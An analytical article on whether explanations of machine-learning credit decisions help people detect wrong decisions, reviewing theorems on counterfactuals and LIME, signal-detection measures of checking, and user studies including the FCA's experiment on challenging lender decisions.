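The researchers judge correctness by the true probability *p(x)* that an applicant with features *x* will repay. The correct decision, given those features, is to approve if *p(x)* is above the lender's threshold. The actual decision uses the model's estimate and the recorded features, either of which may be wrong. The researchers then assume that the reader's rule of thumb is correct in the case being checked, which is the assumption most favorable to the explanation. "Nearby" means within a chosen distance ε of the applicant's recorded features.

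| Explanation | Rule assumed correct | Conflict | Further conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | These two similar applicants deserve the same decision | The model treats them differently | The two are less than ε apart | Some nearby decision is wrong |
| LIME | More of a feature never lowers the probability of repayment | LIME gives the feature a negative weight | LIME samples only nearby points and varies features independently; its mean squared error is below the variance of that feature's term | Some nearby probability estimate is wrong |
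| Anchors, a method for finding decision rules | Certain facts are sufficient for one decision | The anchor is a rule for the opposite decision | The anchor holds for a share 1 − δ of the nearby samples it covers; more than a share δ of all samples satisfy both rules | Some nearby decision is wrong |

None of these results shows that the decision the applicant received is wrong. In one example from the German Credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the acceptance. The tree, which the team had let grow without limit, was also less accurate (68%) than approving everyone would have been (70%).

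The researchers also construct a simple counterexample. Let *x* be an applicant's savings on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the true probability of repayment equal *x*. The model's estimate is 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. The first applicant below comes from the paper, and the second follows from the same model.

| Savings | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Effect of more savings on the estimate | Decision |
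|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Lowers it, against expectation | Approve, correctly |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Raises it, as expected | Approve, wrongly |

The explanation conflicts with the expectation where the decision is right and agrees with it where the decision is wrong.

The theorems don't cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a footnote that one version of Shapley values depends too heavily on distant cases to reveal even nearby errors reliably. The theorems are also about proof, so a conflict can still be a reason to investigate. The researchers consider it a very weak signal because most models make mistakes somewhere. That seems too pessimistic for a simple model whose decisions the officer can recalculate. Removing Ruth's postcode gets her the loan, which matters a great deal if lenders have no right to use postcodes. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise ethical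 objections like this but set them aside to focus on prediction errors.

It proposes three kinds of further evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains other models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random seed. Suppose 65 out of 100 refuse Ruth and 35 approve her. Whichever decision is right, a model drawn at random has at least about a 35% chance of getting it wrong. This assumes that her recorded features are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.
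- **Incorrect data.** If Ruth proves that she never missed a payment, her probability of default falls to 0.29 and the decision changes. This shows that the refusal was wrong, provided that the model is right when it has the correct data.
- **Evidence outside the model.** Ruth might show that she has a permanent job, which her lender's model ignores. If the model's estimates were ideal both with and without this information, using it would not increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

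The result about conflicting models seems a better reason to review decisions than to reverse them, since it doesn't show whether the refusals or the approvals are mistaken. The claim about outside evidence holds at a threshold of 0.5, which Ruth's lender uses. At other thresholds, extra information can increase the number of errors, and the claim holds only if each kind of error is weighted by the cost that the threshold implies.

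To use the evidence about incorrect data, Ruth would have to see her recorded data and test corrected values on the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly propose letting applicants try a limited number of their own counterfactuals. They consider the usual counterfactual explanation an inefficient way to find data errors. For instance, advice to use less of her card limits wouldn't tell Ruth that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment.

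### What agreement is good for

Comparing explanations with experts' expectations is most useful for finding faults that are visible in the explanations, such as reversed signs and coding mistakes. If a model lowers the estimated risk for people with more missed payments, a validator should check how the data encode late payments before looking for a subtle economic reason. The comparison works best on faithful explanations of many decisions, because a coding mistake tends to produce the same strange result repeatedly.

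The "critical" credit histories that lowered risk in the German Credit data are an example. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the widely used version of the data has "severe errors in the coding information". A bad-sounding history may therefore appear to lower risk because its label is wrong. An expert who saw the correct attribution would have reason to check the label, but would lose that reason if a language model presented the history as grounds for refusal.

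If a validator finds no such conflicts in thousands of faithful explanations, the model probably doesn't have a reversed sign in any important feature, but it could still use proxies or have a wrong base. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain-language card to each explanation, stating which conclusions a reader can and cannot draw from it. Ruth's card could state that the eight contributions add up exactly to her score but don't show whether any of them stands in for something else.

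## What it means to check a decision, and how a study can measure it

Checking a credit decision means comparing the stated reasons with the facts and with what should count, then judging whether the decision should stand. Many studies of explanations measure something easier, such as whether people understand an explanation or can use it to predict the model's output. People can do well at those tasks without noticing that a decision is wrong.

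### Six tasks that are easy to confuse

Suppose a loan officer sees all eight of Ruth's contributions, the base of −1.7 and the threshold of 0.5. A researcher could set the officer any of these tasks:

| Task | Question about Ruth | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which feature counted most against her? | The missed payment |
| Prediction | What would the model decide without the missed payment? | Approve, at a probability of 0.29 |
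| Verification | The rule is to refuse at 0.5 or above. Did the lender follow it? | Yes, her probability is 0.55 |
| Detecting a data error | Did she really miss a payment? | Only her payment records can settle this |
| Detecting a logic error | Should her postcode add 0.9? | No, according to the specialists |
| Reliance | Should the refusal stand? | No, because without the postcode she gets the loan |

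An officer can answer recall, prediction and verification questions correctly and still miss the problem with the postcode, because the answers don't depend on what the features mean. If the lender replaced the eight feature names with the letters A to H, the officer could answer those questions just as well, but would have no reason to object to "H +0.9".

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, designed their tasks so that participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. They gave people written rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, or worked out whether a change in the inputs would alter the answer. This is a good way to find out what makes rules hard to use. For example, newly defined concepts affected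 performance more than repeated terms did. But the design can't test whether people detect logic errors, because participants have no prior expectations about the aliens that a rule could violate.

Results for one task may not carry over to another. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, participants without an explanation spent an average of 37 seconds on a question about detecting an error, 52 on predicting the output and 113 on a counterfactual question. They were most accurate at detecting errors, but those questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right on average.

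Finding a logic error doesn't settle whether the decision should stand. If Ruth's income and savings contributed nothing, her log-odds would be 1.0, or 0.1 without the postcode, and the lender would refuse her either way. So researchers have to specify whether participants should object to the reasoning or to the outcome. They also need a standard for what counts as an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes this point about unfair outputs. For the postcode, the standard could be a recorded expert expectation.

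### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Loan officers would decide on applications with the explanation in front of them.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Online recruits might answer questions about an invented applicant like Ruth.
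- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Software might count the features in the explanation.

Testing explanations on the real task provides the strongest evidence, but it is expensive and takes experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people to see which help more. They think scores computed without people are most appropriate once experiments have shown that the general type of explanation works.

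A study's level doesn't determine its task, since an online recruit could look for data errors and a loan officer could take a memory test. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of a simplified task, people predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", so they don't have to consider whether the decision is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim list designing simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one as an open problem.

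### A credit quiz that measured comprehension

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tested explanations of a credit decision on 103 people recruited online and kept 97 of them. Participants read that a bank's neural network had refused a loan application from a man named John. One group saw a fixed explanation and could search the web. The other saw the same explanation with clickable terms that opened short overviews.

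Everyone answered seven questions. Three were about credit inquiries: what an inquiry is, which type affects John's score, and what an example of that type is. The other four were about what the system had decided, how an account becomes delinquent, which process the bank used to decide automatically, and what problems that technology is known to have.

The group with clickable terms scored higher (p = 0.036). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore one from the other group about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The clickable version seemed slower and less satisfying to use, but neither difference was statistically significant.

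The quiz is a reasonable test of whether people can find and understand information about credit. But participants didn't have to judge whether the bank was right to refuse John, and there were no wrong decisions to catch. They could have scored full marks even if the bank had refused him because of his postcode. In the UK financial regulator's later experiment, participants were asked to spot wrong credit decisions.

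### Counting challenges to right and wrong decisions

To measure checking, researchers need to mix right and wrong decisions and record which ones participants challenge. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that they challenge, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that they challenge. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

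d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. People who can't tell right decisions from wrong ones have a d′ of 0. A second measure, the criterion, describes how much evidence they need before they object:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative *c* means that they object readily. Suppose three groups each review 100 decisions, of which 25 are wrong:

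| Group | Wrong decisions challenged | Right decisions challenged | d′ | c | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 | 75 |
| Quick to object | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 65 |
| Distrusts everything | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 | 35 |

Hit rate alone can mislead. The group that distrusts everything has a higher hit rate than the careful group, even though it challenges four-fifths of all decisions regardless of their content. The group that is quick to object also catches more wrong decisions than the careful group, but only because it objects more often. The number of correct responses can mislead too, since someone who accepted all 100 decisions would also get 75 right.

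Studies with few wrong decisions often produce rates of 0 or 1, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds a half to each count and one to each total. An officer who challenges all three wrong decisions and one of nine right ones then has rates of 3.5/4 and 1.5/10, and a d′ of about 2.2. With so few cases, one more false alarm would lower d′ noticeably, so it is better to estimate sensitivity from many decisions.

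*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why the criterion is worth reporting. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant finding a real theme, not catching a mistake by the system.

Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI did. Their criterion was 0.19 lower, or 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their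 criterion was no different.

### The share of wrong cases, confidence and time

How readily an officer should object depends on how many decisions are wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_accept + C_false alarm) / (V_catch + C_miss)]

Here V_accept and V_catch are the values of accepting a right decision and catching a wrong one, and the *C* terms are the costs of the two mistakes. An officer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. If the stakes are equal on both sides, β* is 1 when half of all decisions are wrong and 9 when only 10% are. On this account, over-reliance means demanding more evidence before objecting than the stakes justify, and reflexive suspicion means demanding less.

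When half the decisions in a study are wrong, participants can score well with a level of suspicion that could be excessive at a real lender. With the same sensitivity, the careful group's challenges would be justified 75% of the time in such a study, but only 25% of the time if one decision in ten were wrong. Researchers should therefore report the share of wrong cases and whether participants knew it.

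Confidence is worth recording for each case, but it is not a substitute for accuracy. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. When the system agreed with them, their confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. When it disagreed, their confidence barely fell, from 4.42 to 4.34, and they took longer to decide. An explanation that raises confidence may only confirm what people already thought. Time is also worth recording because a lender needs to know how long each check takes, but a slow answer can reflect either careful checking or confusion.

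Finally, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same cases and model decisions without an explanation. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether people benefited from the explanation or from seeing the model's decision.

### When easier tasks and preferences mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether an easier task could stand in for real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients. The system was wrong about six of the meals. It explained its answers with either four meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

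In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer about a meal's fat content from an explanation that either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either type, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In a second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the system more when it provided them. Yet when the system was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. The prediction task showed no difference in performance, and most people making real decisions preferred the explanation that helped them less with errors.

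Similar meals helped people spot the system's errors better than ingredient lists did, and not just by making them more suspicious. When the system was right, people went against it 22% of the time with similar meals and 19% with ingredient lists, which wasn't a significant difference. Using these averages as rates gives a d′ of about 1.1 for similar meals and 0.8 for ingredient lists.

The second experiment also shows the value of comparison groups. People without AI were right 46% of the time, those with recommendations alone 68%, and those with recommendations and explanations 74%. Recommendations alone accounted for 22 of the 28 percentage points gained over having no AI. Without the recommendations-only group, a study could have credited the whole gain to explanations. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. The two comparison groups had only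 18 and 19 members, although the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. Asking loan officers to think aloud may therefore make them check decisions more carefully than they normally would.

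### Mistakes in plain sight

Explanations can also distract people from the case itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made nearly the same predictions.

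In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its output. But they were no more likely than others to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. To test error detection, the experiment included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

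The third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, found no such difference. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

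The same could happen with a loan officer who sees all eight of Ruth's contributions. The figure for bathrooms was on the screen, just as her postcode's +0.9 would be. Asking the officer for a judgement before showing the model's might help. An automatic warning about unusual cases probably wouldn't, because Ruth's application isn't unusual and the fault is in how the model weighs an ordinary postcode. The experiments also measured how far people moved away from a price, whereas a loan officer has to decide whether to overturn a refusal.

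### Telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones

A newer experiment built contradictions into its explanations. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate the suitability of six job applicants from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate, judging by six graduate students' ratings in a pilot study, and the other three were 40% too low. Half also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score.

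The charts for the inaccurate scores were wrong in ways that a reader could check. One showed an applicant's final grade and English skills counting against them, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The team expected such contradictions to make the errors easier to notice.

With or without charts, people noticed to some extent when scores were inaccurate. Their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. But people who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't, while the charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better, rating their understanding at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without charts.

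The harm was small, since having a chart accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the inaccurate scores. The team also found it in an exploratory analysis, after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. The data are from 2022. All the errors were large and in the same direction, so subtler or more varied errors might produce different results. About 40% of participants had experience as recruiters, and accounting for this didn't change the main findings.

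## Can lay people spot wrong credit decisions with the help of explanations?

Most lay people notice when a credit decision rests on a false fact about the applicant. They are much worse at noticing flaws in the model's logic, and an explanation of that logic can make them worse still. The main evidence is an experiment by staff at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and researchers from the University of Warwick. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to review five credit card decisions and accept or challenge each one.

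### Five decisions and four explanations

Participants imagined they were the applicant. They read a profile with six facts, which they were told to treat as true, and then a letter from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They were warned that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for every correct answer. The algorithm was a small decision tree that the team had built from the FCA's credit records to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

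| | Correct approval | Correct refusal | Data error | Single-feature refusal | Ignored-income refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-collection accounts, last 24 months | 0 | 4 | 0, but the letter says 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late payments, last 24 months | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit already paid off | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Credit limit in use | 11% | 96% | 11% | 11% | 80% |
| Annual income | £40,000 | £21,117 | £40,000 | £180,000 | £280,000 |
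| Total card limit | £2,300 | £400 | £2,300 | £6,000 | £2,000 |

The last two columns show logic errors. In the single-feature case, the tree refuses credit to anyone with a debt-collection account and uses no other feature. In the ignored-income case, it refuses credit because of the late payment, the unpaid balance and the heavy card use, and does not use the income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations:

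- **Plain list:** all six facts, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. The letter warned that the algorithm doesn't always consider all of them.
- **Importance table:** only the facts that the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- **Combined table:** the importance table plus the averages and sources.
- **Combined table with rule:** the same table plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

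The table below gives the percentage of people in each group who responded correctly.

| | Plain list | Importance table | Combined table | Combined table with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Challenged the data error | 92 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Challenged the single-feature refusal | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
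| Challenged the ignored-income refusal | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| All five decisions | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

Each group had about 2,200 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops in the two logic-error rows. In both rows, the table with the rule cut the odds of a challenge by more than half compared with the plain list.

### Data errors against logic errors

The data error was easy to catch because the profile and the letter contradicted each other. In the three groups that saw the algorithm's logic, the data error and the single-feature refusal came with identical letters, which gave one debt-collection account as the only reason. The account was false in the data-error case and real in the single-feature case. In the group that saw the rule, 93% challenged the false account, but only 59% challenged the refusal based on the real one.

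People who challenged a decision also chose a reason from a set of options. According to FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of those who challenged the data error after reading the plain list said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78–80% in the other groups. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that about 64% of people given the plain list both challenged the data error and identified it, compared with 73–76% of those given the other explanations. By this stricter standard, explaining the logic helped people with data errors more than the gain of two or three points in detection suggests.

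For the ignored-income refusal, the plain list does better on the same calculation, at about 31% against 14–17%. The plain list didn't reveal that the algorithm had ignored income, but its readers presumably inferred this from the outcome, because a lender that had considered an income of £280,000 would hardly have refused. The reasons challengers gave in the single-feature case are less informative, because most said that the algorithm had ignored something important, which was also true.

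Explaining the logic did improve comprehension. When asked which change would most help a refused applicant, 83–85% of the groups given the logic answered correctly, compared with 67% of the plain-list group. But the groups given the logic were also less likely to object when the algorithm performed badly.

### Does sensitivity fall, or only the willingness to object?

A lower rate of challenges could mean that people had become more reluctant to object to anything. The sensitivity measure introduced earlier, d′, accounts for this. Belton and colleagues don't report it, so the figures below are calculated from their published rates. A hit is a challenge to the ignored-income refusal, and a false alarm is any failure to accept the correct refusal.

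- Plain list: d′ = z(0.513) − z(0.064) ≈ 1.6
- Combined table with rule: d′ = z(0.315) − z(0.065) ≈ 1.0

The false-alarm rate hardly changed, so the drop looks like a real loss of sensitivity. Calculated the same way, sensitivity fell from about 2.3 to 1.7 for the single-feature refusal and did not change for the data error.

These numbers depend on a single correct refusal, which was easy to judge. The applicant had four debt-collection accounts and was using 96% of a £400 limit, and few people would have challenged the refusal whatever explanation they saw. The 6% rate also includes people who answered "I don't know" or dropped out, since the team counted both as wrong. If the rule did make people more reluctant to object in general, this case might not show it. Several correct refusals of borderline applicants would be a much better test.

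The mix of cases also makes the overall score hard to interpret. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading the letters would have scored 80%. That is higher than the average score in each of the three groups that saw the algorithm's logic.

### Two hypotheses

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses about these results and say that they didn't design the experiment to test either one.

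The salience hypothesis is that simple errors are harder to spot when there is more to read. It fits the results for the data error, where the false entry was one of six rows in the plain list but the only row in the importance table. It doesn't explain the results for the logic errors. The importance table for the single-feature refusal also had one row, and people did worse with it than with the plain list. For the ignored-income refusal, the plain list (six rows by four columns) and the combined table (four rows by six columns) both had 24 entries, but 51% of people challenged the decision with the list and 36% with the table.

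The confirmatory-information hypothesis is that people who see a model's logic check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. In the single-feature case, the rule was to refuse credit if the number of debt-collection accounts exceeded 0.5, and the applicant had one. A reader can confirm in seconds that the lender applied the rule, and may then feel no need to question the rule itself.

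The clearest evidence for this comes from the two groups with the combined table, because the rule was the only difference between them. Adding it reduced challenges by 12 points for the single-feature refusal, five for the ignored-income refusal and two for the data error, and made no difference for the correct decisions. This establishes the rule's effect well, but doesn't explain it. Some participants may have read the rule as the lender's policy and thought a lender was entitled to refuse anyone with a recent debt-collection account, in which case they accepted the rule after considering it rather than failing to question it.

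The rule may also have made a challenge seem pointless. According to the letter, the tool doesn't make decisions on its own, but the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application. About 34% of the people who saw the rule knew that the tool flags risky applications for manual review, compared with 45% of those who saw the same table without the rule.

Belton and colleagues also cite confidence in support of the hypothesis. In the plain-list group, 72% said they would feel confident disagreeing with a decision, compared with 76–78% in the other groups. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% in the plain-list group and 74–78% in the others. But confidence with the combined table was about 76% whether or not the rule was included. The question was also how confident people would feel disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", so someone could truthfully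 answer "very confident" and still overlook every logic error.

The comparison between the plain list and the importance table is a weaker test of the hypothesis because the table both added the algorithm's logic and removed every fact the algorithm had ignored. Readers of the plain list saw an income of £280,000 next to an average of £43,166, while the other groups saw the income only in the profile, without the average. Separating the two changes would require a fifth group whose explanation listed all six facts and marked the unused ones. That explanation might well have worked better than the plain list, since it would have told people directly that the algorithm ignored their income.

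### What counted as a wrong decision

The team labelled decisions as correct or incorrect using its own simplified predictions of missed payments. The applicants are hypothetical, so nobody can check whether they repaid. This hardly matters for the data error, because anyone can see that the letter contradicts the profile. The label for the ignored-income refusal is more debatable. This applicant earns £280,000 but has paid late, has paid off only 2% of what they owe and is using 80% of a £2,000 limit. Under the Five Cs, the applicant has excellent capacity but doubtful character, and a loan officer might reasonably refuse.

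If the refusal was defensible, the group that saw the rule did better than the plain-list group. The safest description of the result is that the explanation raised the share of people who accepted the same refusal of the same applicant from about half to more than two-thirds. Belton and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria and that the risk of missed payments is probably only one of them.

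The experiment also left out a no-explanation group, because the team thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. It therefore can't show whether the plain list helped people do better than they would have with only the profile and the decision.

Finally, both logic errors were failures to consider something favourable, whereas the model Ruth's lender uses considers her postcode when it shouldn't. An importance table would show the postcode and its effect, while a plain list would show the postcode but not whether it mattered. The FCA results could easily be reversed for an error like that. But in the apartment experiments described earlier, the faulty figure for bathrooms was also on the screen, and people who saw it corrected the price less.

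### Four explanation styles and the need for cognition

The FCA's participants judged a decision that a lender had already made. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) had 288 people make the decisions themselves with an AI system's advice. The system, a random forest trained on a public dataset of 614 loan requests, was right 83% of the time on test data. Participants decided on eight practice loans with feedback and then eight more without it.

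The study compared six groups of about 48 people. One group had no AI advice. Another saw the system's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus an explanation: three similar applications, a SHAP chart, a decision rule or three counterfactuals.

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it didn't. Its estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct decision was 0.34, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. The p-value was 0.035, above the 0.01 threshold they used because they tested several hypotheses. Counterfactuals had a similar effect (0.39, p = 0.015), and no pair of groups differed significantly.

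The system's stated confidence mattered far more than the style of explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people followed the advice by about 3.4. This was unfortunate in this study because the system was highly confident about two of the three loans it got wrong, but only two of the five it got right.

Cau and Spano report that people followed wrong advice 72–85% of the time, depending on the loan. On average, people followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice 69% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. They decided correctly on about 52% of the loans, and would have reached 62.5% by always following the system.

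An exploratory analysis found more encouraging results for counterfactuals. Their estimated effect on the log-odds of a correct decision was 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the advice was right. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals help overall but can confuse people when the advice is already correct. A different reading fits better if the statistical model uses wrong advice as its baseline, as such models often do. Counterfactuals would then have multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the system was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03), which is what a good explanation should do. But this is one of many patterns the researchers examined, and the group had only 48 people, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

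People rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than SHAP charts. As in the FCA experiment, the explanation people felt most comfortable with wasn't the one most likely to help them.

The study also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking and might help them get more out of explanations. Cau and Spano split participants at the median score on a six-item questionnaire and found practically no difference in accuracy (an odds ratio of 1.03, p = 0.78) or in how hard people found the task. Both groups said they relied most on the loan's details, then on the explanation, and least on the system's recommendation, confidence and accuracy. A median split is crude, but the original scores gave no significant result either.

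### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

Lay readers may also understand every figure in an explanation but draw conclusions that don't follow from it. For example, Ruth's explanation covers only her own case, but a reader might conclude from it that missed payments matter most for all of the lender's applicants.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. The participants studied explanations of a model trained on six features from the HELOC data. The researchers presented the model as one that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of the same applicant's score and answered four questions about each one, though no explanation contained the answers to all four.

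People mostly read the stated information correctly, but when the answer wasn't there, they rarely said so:

- With a feature attribution, four of the nine assumed that a feature's sign showed which way to change it. But a low value can count against an applicant even if a somewhat higher one would be worse.
- With a counterfactual, seven assumed that the features it changed were the ones that had mattered most to the original score.
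- With a chart of how the score would respond to changes in one feature, all nine took the steepest curve to be the most important feature. All nine also assumed that the curves applied to other applicants.

Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Some people settled on a favourite explanation and treated any apparent agreement with the others as proof they had read it correctly. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations didn't solve the problem either, because it never pointed out the error in the original inference.

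The researchers then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that tells people when an explanation can't answer their question, and why, and then shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or response charts. One group had only the explanation, another also had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

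| Correct answers, all ten questions | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Response chart | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For feature attributions, people answered the four answerable questions with 67.6% accuracy when they had the explanation alone, 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the full Navigator. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that people recognised an unanswerable question about 37%, 50% and 73% of the time, respectively.

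Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, so the Navigator didn't raise this score simply by making people answer "cannot tell" more often. Part of the gain over the explanation alone may come from practice, since people with a chatbot had to ask at least ten questions and took about 16 minutes in total, compared with 10 for people with only the explanation. Practice can't easily explain the Navigator's advantage over the limited chatbot, because those two groups spent nearly the same time.

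Xuan and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a score was right, so their experiment doesn't test whether people can catch wrong decisions. It is still relevant to checking, because an applicant who misreads a feature attribution may challenge the wrong thing, or follow advice they think it gives and make their next application worse.

### Formats that professionals prefer

Maathuis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, asked which visual formats work best for explanations in finance. The six users they studied were professionals rather than lay people: three underwriters at a business lender and three consultants who dealt with possible fraud at an insurer. Each compared 19 or 20 designs, covering feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and rules, and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and usefulness. Four other specialists, including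 a compliance officer, judged the designs in a workshop. The six users tended to prefer short visual explanations, while the workshop participants often wanted more complete and technical ones.

Most of the rankings are unreliable because they come from so few people. For feature importance, two of the three underwriters ranked the same design first, and the third ranked it second. If three people ranked five designs at random, one of the designs would do at least that well 16% of the time. The most consistent preference was for one of the rule-based designs, which four of the six users ranked first.

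Given what the rule did in the FCA experiment, that preference is a good reason to test whether the design helps people spot errors. The study collected only preferences and ratings from users, so it didn't test this, or measure whether any design "reduces over-reliance on AI outputs". Seven experts who helped draw up the study's requirements for a good explanation gave that requirement an average of 1.5 out of two stars.

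### Why the results differ

The four studies measured quite different things:

| Study | People per group | Task | Wrong decisions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues | About 2,200 | Accept or challenge a lender's decision | 3 of 5 | Table with rule against plain list: 18 and 20 points fewer challenges to logic errors |
| Cau and Spano | 48 | Decide on a loan with AI advice | 3 of 8 | No significant difference in accuracy between explanation styles |
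| Xuan and colleagues | About 53 | Answer questions about an explanation | None | Navigator against explanation alone: 27 and 32 points more correct answers |
| Maathuis and colleagues | 3 or 4 | Rank and rate designs | None | Preferences only |

The FCA experiment found that explaining a model's logic did harm, while Cau and Spano found no clear effect in either direction. Sample size alone could explain this apparent conflict. Each of Cau and Spano's groups made about 144 decisions with wrong advice, so any difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Cau and Spano could easily have missed an effect as large as the 11-point drop that the importance table caused in the ignored-income case.

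The studies also used different comparisons. Cau and Spano's participants saw the applicant's details in every group, and the explanation was added to those details. In the FCA experiment, the plain list was one of the explanations, and the groups that saw the logic got a letter with part of that list missing. An explanation may do less harm when it is added to the full data than when it replaces them.

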